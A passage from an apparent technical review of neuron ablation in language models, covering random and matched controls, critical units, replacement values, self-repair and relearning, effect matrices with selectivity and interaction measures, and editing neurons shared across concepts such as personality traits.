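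A large weight between a neuron and a word is therefore weak evidence that the neuron serves that word's concept, and filling in the table of neurons and concepts from the weights alone would include some connections that never matter in practice. Turner and colleagues measured these effects on ordinary text, with the rest of the model intact. An ablation could remove some of the components that override a link like the one to "utions", but how often that happens is unknown.

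## Checking that ablation removed the concept and not general ability

A neuron's rank for a concept is only a prediction of what ablating the neuron will do. NEAT tested that prediction for hate speech without controls, so general damage could explain the result. The risk grows with the number of concepts, because a set of neurons whose ablation damages the whole model will do so in every combination that includes it. Each set should be checked for general damage on its own before being combined with others.

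| Check | False result it guards against |
|---|---|
| Ablate matched random neurons | Any damage of this size would have had the same effect |
| Test unrelated text and tasks | The set contains neurons the model needs for everything |
| Measure the outcome a user would see | Probabilities shift but the output doesn't improve |
| Try other replacement values | The effect comes from the value put in, not from the information taken out |
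| Test for recovery | Other parts of the model hide the set's role or take it over |

### Random neurons and what to match

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of random neurons in the same layers. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) did this for grammar neurons in Llama-3-8B. The study gave the model unfinished sentences and estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the next word. It selected neurons that were often among the top contributors and that favoured some word classes (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs) over others, which left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Ablating these neurons changed the next word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for random neurons. Adjectives changed most often (59.2%) and nouns least often (22.3%).

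Switching off a random 1.1% of neurons is evidently not enough to disturb the model's grammar. But the comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect from the selected set, because all its neurons contribute heavily to the next word, while most random neurons contribute little to anything. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also switched off the neurons for all four classes together, and general damage to the model's processing of the sentence would change the part of speech too. A fairer control would have been the neurons, about 1,400 of them, that were frequent top contributors but that the statistical filter discarded because they showed no clear preference for a word class.

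Later studies match their random controls on more than the number of neurons. *DV-Lens* (2026), which intervenes on columns of weight matrices, compares each selected column with a random one of similar size. The interventions succeeded 30.8% of the time on selected columns and 3.1% on random ones, though this comparison uses a single random draw. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) matches the size of the change instead. It shifts language neurons from their average activation on one language to their average on the others, then shifts random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts did about 1% as much damage to the target language, and they damaged other languages equally.

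The number of random sets also matters, because some do far more damage than others. For each of 16 Python constructs, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that respond to it most and compared the loss with the average for 200 random sets. Zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss more for 14 of the 16, by a median of 0.40 nats. However, the neurons selected for `for` loops are concentrated among those that respond to many constructs, so zeroing them may do more damage partly because they are important in general.

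*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared the selected edit with only five random sets per model. In one setting, four of the five prevented loops at least as well as the selected edit, so the study does not claim that the selected units are special there. Even beating all five would be weak evidence, since a sixth random set would do so one time in six.

### Neurons that every task needs

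Random sets will usually miss the few units a model needs to function, so the model can still perform well after a random ablation even when the concept's set contains those units. Testing the model on unrelated text and tasks after ablating the concept's set directly checks for lost general ability.

Qin and colleagues searched for such critical units in 21 models. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and switched them off one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 units, depending on the model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a value of 18 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 18 tokens. In three models with 70 billion parameters or slightly more, scores on seven benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and factual questions, fell to zero. The search found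 the same units for different texts and languages, provided the text was longer than about ten tokens.

A method for finding concept neurons could therefore select the same critical units for every concept. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for units that were among the most active on four different prompts: a general knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 30 such units out of 1.2 million, and switching these off reduced the scores on all four matching benchmarks to zero. Ranking neurons by average activation could put these units near the top for both hateful text and past tense. A causal score like NEAT's for hate speech could also select them, since it favours neurons that affect every word.

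Some rankings by size avoid this problem. When Qin and colleagues switched off the 1,000 units with the largest activations in three large models, perplexity rose only modestly. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect in five models.

A single test of general ability is not enough, because ablation can affect one measure far more than another. With its critical units turned off, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all of Ji and colleagues' benchmarks, yet its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. When the super weights study zeroed a few individual weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The random control also needs several tests, since ablating one random set of units in Qwen3-8B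 left general knowledge intact but cut the mathematics score from 94.2% to 63.8%.

Even two sets that pass separately may fail together. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B, with results such as these:

| Units switched off | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| First and second | 19.6 |
| Third and fourth | 19.1 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

If the hate speech set contained the first two units and the gender set the other two, ablating either set alone would appear to do little harm, but ablating both would destroy the model. Researchers can search for critical units once per model and exclude them from every concept's list, but they still need to test the combined set separately.

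### Whether the output improves

An ablation can shift probabilities in the intended direction without doing anything useful. Earlier studies found that activating the neurons for a language could make a model write in it. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tried this on chat models that sometimes answer in the wrong language even when the prompt names the right one. They ranked neurons by how well their activations separate the target language from others, took 1,000 from each end of the ranking, and fixed each neuron's activation at its median on target-language text.

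Across four models, six languages and two tasks, they report that output in the wrong language fell by 0.83% on average, while task performance, measured as overlap with a reference answer, rose by 0.1%. The individual results they list average to a larger reduction in wrong-language output, about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese. In other cases the intervention sometimes increased wrong-language output. For example, the share of BLOOMZ's Indonesian summaries in the wrong language rose from 13% to 34%.

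Xie and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. First, the neurons affect content as well as language. When Llama-3-8B answered questions in Japanese, the intervention changed the language of 16% of answers, but it moved the meaning closer to or further from the reference in 37%, about equally often in each direction. Leaving out neurons that the target language shares with English did not help. Second, the intervention usually made target-language tokens more likely, but rarely made them the most likely. The models always output the most likely token, so a token that rose from tenth place to second still did not appear in the answer.

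For hate speech, the equivalent test would check whether the model writes fewer hateful continuations while the quality of its continuations stays the same. A lower probability for one hateful word doesn't show that.

### The replacement value

The value that replaces a neuron's activation can matter more than which neurons one ablates. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama used several methods to replace the activations of a random half of the attention neurons (components of the attention heads' outputs) in Mistral 7B.

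| Replacement value | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% |
| Each neuron's most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from random or generated text | 18–27% |

Every ablated row lacks the original activations of half the neurons, so most of the damage in the last row comes from the replacement values. Values taken from another text carry information about that text, which misleads later layers. Replacing activations with zero works fairly well here because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero.

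Setting critical units to zero can do more damage than other changes to their activations. Qin and colleagues scaled the activations of seven such units in Llama-3.3-70B. Halving them raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, and reversing their sign raised it to 25.8, but zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Using the mean instead of zero isn't always safer. When Ji and colleagues set the critical units in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to their average values, the model still scored zero on every benchmark.

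Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacement values. They use pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. For the statement under test, let $m$ be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Setting the neuron to $v$ then gives a dose of

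$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have had on the other statement.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.1 on a true statement and 2.9 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the difference. Setting it to zero moves it thirty times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, a dose of −30, so any resulting damage may have little to do with truth. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but can give a large dose on individual pairs, especially when the two activations are close together. For a concept such as past tense, each neuron could be set to the midpoint of its activations on matched sentences. If an effect appears when neurons are set to zero but disappears when they are set to the midpoint, it probably comes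 from removing their usual level of activation rather than from removing the concept.

### Compensation and relearning

Later layers can partly compensate for an ablation within the same forward pass. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads across several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to the final normalisation step and part to small groups of neurons that counteract the head.

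When a neuron is turned off, later layers can compensate for it, making an important neuron look dispensable. NEAT's score can't detect this compensation because it leaves out the later layers, so checking for it requires running the full model with the neurons off.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later neurons follow the same rule before and after the ablation, and don't respond to the damage itself. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score for "true" and a later neuron, which takes the first one's output as input, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If the first neuron is removed, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. This smaller drop makes the later neuron appear to repair the damage.

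Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of their intervention on the one or two neurons that carry just over half of the true-or-false judgement in each of four models. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to that strength, and 52 of those 68 counteracted the original signal. A backup that switches on only after damage would have responded only above a threshold. In models with two main neurons, weak interventions on both moved the later neurons and directions by more than the sum of the separate effects, so compensation is also a source of interaction. The evidence covers one task at one token, and the team chose later neurons and directions whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth.

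Models can also recover over the course of an answer, which a test that stops at the next token would miss. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself while being steered. Ablating 26 SAE features linked to self-correction made it less common, but ablating three random sets of features with matched activation statistics did not. Both kinds of ablation affected the quality of first attempts similarly, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop in self-correction.

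Retraining can restore an ability that ablation removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then removed the half of the neurons most associated with place names. In DistilBERT, the overall score for recognising names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 and returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. That data included labelled place names, so the experiment shows that the remaining neurons can relearn the task when taught, but doesn't show whether the concept would return without such training.

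The results for a second model, DistilGPT2, fail the random-neuron check. Removing the place-name neurons lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.385, but removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues take the first drop as confirmation that they removed important features, although random removal lowered the score by over four times as much.

In their DistilBERT data, the neurons most associated with place names were at first concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" still did, but it also began responding to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". A list of concept neurons may therefore be out of date after fine-tuning, and some neurons may serve more concepts than before. The critical units seem more stable, since Qin and colleagues found that switching off the same ones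 still broke other versions of two 70-billion-class models, including differently trained ones.

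## Measuring what a change to one concept does to the others

Switching off the neurons for one concept can affect other concepts even when the model passes every check for general damage. For example, switching off a model's hate speech neurons might leave its arithmetic and general knowledge intact but make it worse at telling whether a biography calls for "he" or "she". To find such effects, researchers have to measure every concept again after switching off each set of neurons.

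### The effect matrix

These measurements fit into a square table, the effect matrix. Each row stands for the concept whose neurons are off, and each column for a concept measured. If $m_j$ is the model's score on concept $j$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=m_j(\text{neurons for } i \text{ off})-m_j(\text{intact model}).$$

The diagonal holds the intended effects, and every other entry is an off-target effect. A common choice of score is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the concept. It is 0 at a probability of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. Here is an invented example in log-odds:

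| Neurons switched off | Hate speech | Gender | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gender | −0.4 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Past tense | −1.6 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, summarise such a matrix with two ratios. Selectivity compares an intended effect with the side effects in the same row, and independence compares it with the other effects in the same column:

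$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|D_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|D_{ij}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|D_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|D_{ji}|}.$$

In the example, the hate speech neurons are fairly selective, at 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. Hate speech has an independence of only 1, because switching off the past-tense neurons reduces it nearly as much as switching off its own neurons. The past-tense neurons have a selectivity of 0.6, so they change the other concepts more than they change past tense.

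Both ratios fall as one measures more concepts, since each new concept adds to the denominator. A selectivity of 2 among three concepts is therefore not comparable with a selectivity of 2 among ten. Noise also lowers the ratios, because taking absolute values turns random errors into apparent side effects. Suppose the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten concepts, the absolute values of the nine off-target errors would add up to about 0.36 on average, and an intervention with an intended effect of 0.3 would typically score below 1 even if it had no side effects. Repeating the measurements with random neurons or new test texts gives a rough estimate of this noise.

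### Two interventions at once

The matrix describes one intervention at a time. For two, researchers compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. The interaction between interventions $i$ and $j$, measured on concept $k$, is

$$I_{ij}^{(k)}=D_{\{i,j\}k}-D_{ik}-D_{jk},$$

where $D_{\{i,j\}k}$ is the change in concept $k$ with both sets of neurons off.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the model gives the right pronoun with 98% probability, and each of two interventions lowers its log-odds by 2. Either one alone reduces the probability to 87%, a drop of 11 points. If the effects add up in log-odds, both together reduce it to 47%, a drop of 51 points. This looks like a large interaction on the probability scale, but it comes only from the shape of the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. Mueller and colleagues use log-odds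 for this reason.

Other interactions are large on any reasonable scale. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off either of two pairs of critical units alone did little damage. If the two effects added up in the logarithm of perplexity, switching off all four units would have raised perplexity from 17.9 to 20.9. Qin and colleagues found that it rose to about 1.6 million.

Ten concepts have 45 pairs. Testing them all takes 56 versions of the model: the intact one, ten with one concept's neurons turned off, and 45 with two concepts' neurons turned off. Running each version on 500 test sentences per concept takes 280,000 runs. These tests don't measure interactions among three or more concepts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. Ten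 concepts have 1,013 such terms, and measuring them all requires testing all 1,024 on/off combinations, or about 5 million runs.

One shortcut that takes little compute is to switch off all ten sets together and compare the effect with the sum of the ten single effects. The difference is the total of all the interactions, although positive and negative ones can cancel out.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates individual interactions from a sample of combinations. The method records the model's output for random combinations of concepts switched on or off, fits decision trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It tests two to eight times $n\log_2 n$ combinations, where $n$ is the number of concepts. For ten concepts this is 66 to 266 combinations, which saves little if only pairs matter. For twenty, it is at most about 700 of the more than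 one million possible combinations.

The method relies on interactions being few and hierarchical, so that a group of three seldom interacts strongly unless pairs within it do. Butler and colleagues found this pattern among the words and image patches of model inputs. They also used the method to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B, and could remove more heads than with a method that ignores interactions. It is not yet known whether sets of concept neurons follow the same pattern.

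### One male and one female neuron

In NEAT's stereotype test, Kavuri and colleagues gave gpt2-large 561 pairs of sentences and counted how often it preferred the stereotyped sentence in each pair. They did this with a male neuron turned off, with a female neuron turned off, and with both off at once.

| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped sentence preferred | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 344 | 0.461 |
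| 1 male | 311 | 0.218 |
| 1 female | 320 | 0.284 |
| Both, if the effects add up | 287 | 0.041 |
| Both, observed | 284 | 0.025 |

The male neuron accounts for a drop of 33 pairs and the female neuron for a drop of 24. If these effects were additive, the count would be 344 − 33 − 24 = 287. The observed count is 284, an interaction of −3. In log-odds, the interaction is −0.016. On both scales, the two neurons together reduce the preference slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

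A difference of three sentence pairs is too small to interpret. The count fell from 320 with one female neuron switched off to 294 with three, then rose to 304 with five. Both changes are several times larger than the three-pair interaction. Chance could also easily produce an interaction this small. If 20 of the 561 pairs each contributed +1 or −1 at random, the total would typically be off by four or five.

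The counts also don't show what happens to individual sentences. If switching off either neuron alone changes the model's preference on a pair, that pair is counted twice in the sum of the separate effects but only once in the joint effect, which makes the joint effect smaller than the sum. Other pairs change only when both neurons are off, which makes the joint effect larger. These effects can cancel out, so a joint effect close to the sum doesn't show that the neurons act separately. Measuring the size of each preference in log-probability would give much more information than recording only its direction.

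Even a precise result for this pair would provide little evidence about how concepts interact, because both neurons come from the same study of gender and the test measures only gender stereotypes. Testing a pair of one hate speech neuron and one gender neuron on both concepts would come closer to providing the information a developer needs.

Switching off eleven male neurons reduced the count to 282, and switching off eleven female neurons reduced it to 281, but these results don't show whether the ablations removed the stereotype or impaired the model's judgement. Switching off all 22 neurons together could have settled this. If the two effects are specific and add up, the count should fall to about 219, or 39%, a clear preference for the anti-stereotyped sentence, whereas a loss of judgement would keep it near 50%. Kavuri and colleagues list joint ablations of up to eleven neurons from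 each set in their method, but report results only for one neuron from each.

### Effects that add up but spread

Mueller and colleagues measured side effects and interactions in the same experiment. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct labels for every sentence and could control how often two labels occurred together. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They used about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. In some versions of the training data, they made science sentences positive more often, up to a perfect correlation between the two labels.

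They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the usual measures, the SAE features separated the concepts well. Most features were informative about only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. The one weakness was that each concept tended to involve many features, and a classifier typically needed about ten before its performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might not change the concept it represented, but would seldom change others.

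To test this, they took the feature whose activation correlated best with each label and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A linear probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every label changed. The average selectivity was as follows, for SAEs trained on data where positive sentiment and science had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9:

| SAE type | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
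|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

(A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of its most active features, and a sparse shift SAE learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.)

All the averages are below 1, so a typical feature changed the other concepts more in total than its own. The total is large partly because it covers seven to nine labels and counts a change of tense twice, once for "past" and once for "present". The average side effect was about half the size of the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and about one-seventh at 0.84. Some features were much more selective than average, and the best had a selectivity of 1.29.

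Correlated training data does not explain the side effects. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two. The correlation could still affect the text the models wrote. Mueller and colleagues steered Gemma towards science as it continued "Once upon a time". With an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, Gemma wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always coincided, it described the girl as "brave".

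Next they steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. The sums predicted the joint effects with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit, so the features barely interacted even though they had many side effects.

These two results are compatible. Suppose steering a sentiment feature adds 2 to sentiment and 3 to tense, while steering a tense feature adds 1 to sentiment and 2 to tense. If steering both adds 3 to sentiment and 5 to tense, the interaction is zero, even though steering the sentiment feature changes tense more than it changes sentiment.

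The difference comes down to slope and curvature. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the rest of the model gives concept $k$ when the activations are $x$, and let two interventions add $a$ and $b$ to them. For small changes, the effect of the first is about $\nabla f_k\cdot a$, which depends on the slope of $f_k$. The interaction is

$$f_k(x+a+b)-f_k(x+a)-f_k(x+b)+f_k(x)=a^\top \bar H_k\, b,$$

where $\bar H_k$ is the average curvature of $f_k$ over the region between the four points. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a result of this form for the interaction between one component and the rest of the model. If $f_k$ is linear, the curvature is zero and so is every interaction, but the slopes can take any value. Strength matters too, since halving both changes roughly halves the side effects and cuts the interaction to a quarter. Larger changes can bring interactions back, and adding several steering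 vectors at once can make a model's output collapse.

The near-perfect fit is stronger evidence for some SAEs than for others. Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift SAEs on the final layer, the same layer the linear probe uses to detect the concepts. The effects were bound to add up almost exactly because there are no non-linear layers in between. Interventions with the ReLU and Top-K SAEs happen in the middle of the model, so additivity was not guaranteed there. Even for these SAEs, the wide range of intervention strengths makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach, because the strongest interventions account for most of the variation and small interactions barely lower $R^2$.

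Features that looked separate failed to give selective control because a feature's activation shows which texts it responds to, while the effect of steering depends on how later layers process the direction the feature adds. A feature could respond only to science sentences and still add a direction that later layers process partly as present tense. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the probe, rather than by correlation, produced much larger effects but slightly lower selectivity, since a feature with a large effect on one concept may also have large effects on others.

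Making the features closer to orthogonal has had mixed results so far. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) measured interference partly by text overlap. The score improved from 0.761 to 0.819 for animal features but did not improve for location features.

The low selectivity may not carry over to neuron ablation, because setting a feature to five times its maximum takes the model well outside its normal range, while zeroing a neuron usually changes less. The sentences also come from a narrow grammar, and the effects were measured with a probe, not in the text. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that two concepts are separate merely because their features don't interact.

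### Twelve relations in Llama-2

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of factual knowledge, provides an effect matrix for neurons. Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for neurons tied to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", regardless of the company or person involved. They studied 12 relations in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They counted each output of the three weight matrices in every feed-forward block as a neuron, for a total of 835,584 in the smaller model and about 1.3 million in the larger one.

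For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activation distinguished questions about that relation from questions about the others, and kept the top 3,000. They then set these neurons' activations to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts for every relation. Accuracy on the relation whose neurons were zeroed usually fell considerably, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

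Liu and colleagues describe three properties. The first, cumulativity, means that the model loses more of a relation's facts as more of that relation's neurons are switched off. The number needed varies widely between relations. Switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off. The facts the model retained tended to be more common in a large public text collection, so frequent repetition in training may make a fact more robust.

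One test of whether the neurons act together used the 103 facts, across the 12 relations, that the smaller model still recalled with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. With only the additional 2,000 neurons off, the model lost just 25 of these facts, so it lost the other 78 only when both groups were off.

Purely additive effects could produce this result, even though it looks like a strong interaction. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 3 points, and ablating either group of neurons reduces that lead by 2. The answer then changes only when both groups are ablated. Accuracy records only whether the lead is positive, so it can't distinguish this case from a true interaction. Liu and colleagues also selected the 103 facts because the model still got them right after the first ablation, which favours facts that the model gets wrong only when both groups are ablated.

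The second property, versatility, means that a relation's neurons also support other relations. Switching off the neurons for a person's father reduces accuracy on questions about their mother, and switching off those for stars and constellations reduces accuracy on questions about which continent a landmark is in. The effects can be one-sided. In both models, switching off the neurons for the sport a person plays strongly affects answers about their position, but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues identified the neurons using English questions, but switching them off usually lowered accuracy in other languages too.

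The third property, which the paper calls interference, is that switching off one relation's neurons improves recall of another. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rises when the neurons for any of five other relations are switched off. Switching off the CEO neurons slightly improves answers about company headquarters in both models. This report uses the term more broadly, for every off-target effect, harmful or helpful, and for interactions. Selectivity ignores the sign of an effect, so it counts an unplanned improvement as a side effect.

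Some of the smaller improvements may be noise. With 50 test facts per relation, a single answer changes the score by two percentage points, and each model has 132 off-target entries where an improvement could appear by chance. The effects also differ between models. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country makes the smaller model better at naming the landmark's continent but makes the larger model worse. An effect matrix measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the effects in another, even within the same family.

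### What overlap predicts

In the smaller Llama-2 model, the concepts of mothers and fathers share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and occupation and sports position share 297, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Comparing neuron lists takes far less computation than filling in an effect matrix, but Liu and colleagues found that a large overlap does not necessarily mean a large side effect. Overlap is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why changing sport affects position but changing position does not affect sport.

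*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a similar result for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward networks, called experts. Of the nine concepts tested, changing the routing to promote a concept worked well for religion and money, and mostly affected their own words. Promoting weaker concepts also raised the probability of other concepts' words, but the similarity between two concepts' routes did not predict which other concepts were affected.

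Overlap is more useful for broad categories. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built a matrix of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the largest estimated effect. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains.

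They then ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on each of the 45 other tasks, for 2,070 combinations in all. They ablated each neuron by replacing its activation with its value on a slightly different version of the test question, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
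| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This kind of ablation tends to produce small effects across domains, because a grammar neuron has almost the same activation for both sums, so replacing one activation with the other changes little. But Han and colleagues got similar results with mean and zero ablation, so this is not the main explanation for the small effects.

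If each domain counts as one concept, selectivity is roughly 15 for language, 3.6 for formal reasoning and 1.3 for the other two domains, all higher than the averages Mueller and colleagues found. Selectivity is poor when each task counts as a separate concept, because losses on other tasks in the same domain are then off-target effects. Changing the neurons chosen for one formal reasoning task lowers the model's performance on the other formal reasoning tasks by 32%.

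Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies is probably due to how closely related their concepts are. One study compares distant abilities such as grammar and social reasoning, while the other compares the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of a sentence, which all describe the same few words. The studies also measure side effects differently. Mueller and colleagues count a small shift in log-odds, which wouldn't affect accuracy unless it changed an answer. Hate speech, insults and negative sentiment are more like tasks within one domain, so a developer who changes one should expect sizeable side effects on the others.

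### Where large interactions appear

Interactions between individual neurons are mostly small. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 on/off combinations of 12 feed-forward neurons on two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question about the country usually makes the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs clearly interacted.

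Interactions between neurons can add up to a substantial effect even when large ones are rare. On average, groups of these neurons had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up their single effects. Yavuz counted a pair as interacting only if the interaction was at least 5% of the whole group's effect, but a group of 12 neurons contains 66 pairs. If each pair's interaction lowered the total by just 0.3%, the total would be about 20% lower, though no pair would reach the threshold. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) also tested pairs of important feed-forward neurons, 184 in a Llama model and 43 in a Qwen model, and found interactions that varied from prompt to prompt with no consistent pattern.

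Additive effects also don't show that neurons carry a concept. In a second experiment, Yavuz had a small Qwen model choose between two possible capitals for a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, their effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing them had a similar effect on new questions. Yet replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant the model relied on rather than information about a particular capital.

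Interactions are largest among components that do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 combinations of six neurons linked to "an" before a vowel and found that they could partly replace one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this backup effect in attention heads that help a model complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Ablating the three main heads reduced the right name's lead by only 0.28, because backup heads remained. Ablating all eleven main and backup heads reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive.

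Interactions can also change the sign of an effect. On the same kind of sentence, Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 known to perform the task and the 118 others. Ablating the 118 reduced the right name's lead by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but increased it by 1.08 when the 26 were already ablated, so ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating the 26 alone. The same could happen with sets of concept neurons. The gender neurons might help a model choose the right pronoun when the rest of the model is intact but hinder it once the hate speech neurons are off, and an effect matrix built from single ablations would not show this.

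## Editing neurons that serve more than one concept

Related concepts often share many of their top neurons, as "mothers" and "fathers" do in Llama-2, so an edit aimed at one will usually change some of the other's neurons too. A developer can leave a shared neuron alone, change it less, or change it only when its activation looks typical of the target concept.

### Leaving shared neurons alone

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, tried to edit only the neurons specific to a personality trait. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct express more or less of five traits, such as openness and extraversion. An earlier method, NPTI, changes about 20,000 feed-forward neurons to push a trait in one direction. The unedited model solves 75.4% of the mathematics word problems in GSM8K. Strengthening a trait with NPTI lowered this score by an average of 16 points, and weakening one lowered it by an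 average of 41.

DPN-LE compares each neuron's average activation on 1,000 texts that strongly express the trait and 1,000 that express its opposite. It keeps a neuron if the two averages differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations and the difference is among the largest 0.5%. This leaves about 1,400 neurons per trait. Adding a multiple of the difference to their activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Strengthening a trait lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 10 points, and weakening it lowered them by 5. A language model rated how strongly the answers expressed the trait, and DPN-LE scored 9.1 out of 10, close to NPTI's 9.4.

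These figures make the trade-off look better than it is, because they come from different settings. Zheng and colleagues measured the losses on GSM8K at a strength of 0.8, where the average trait score was only 8.0.

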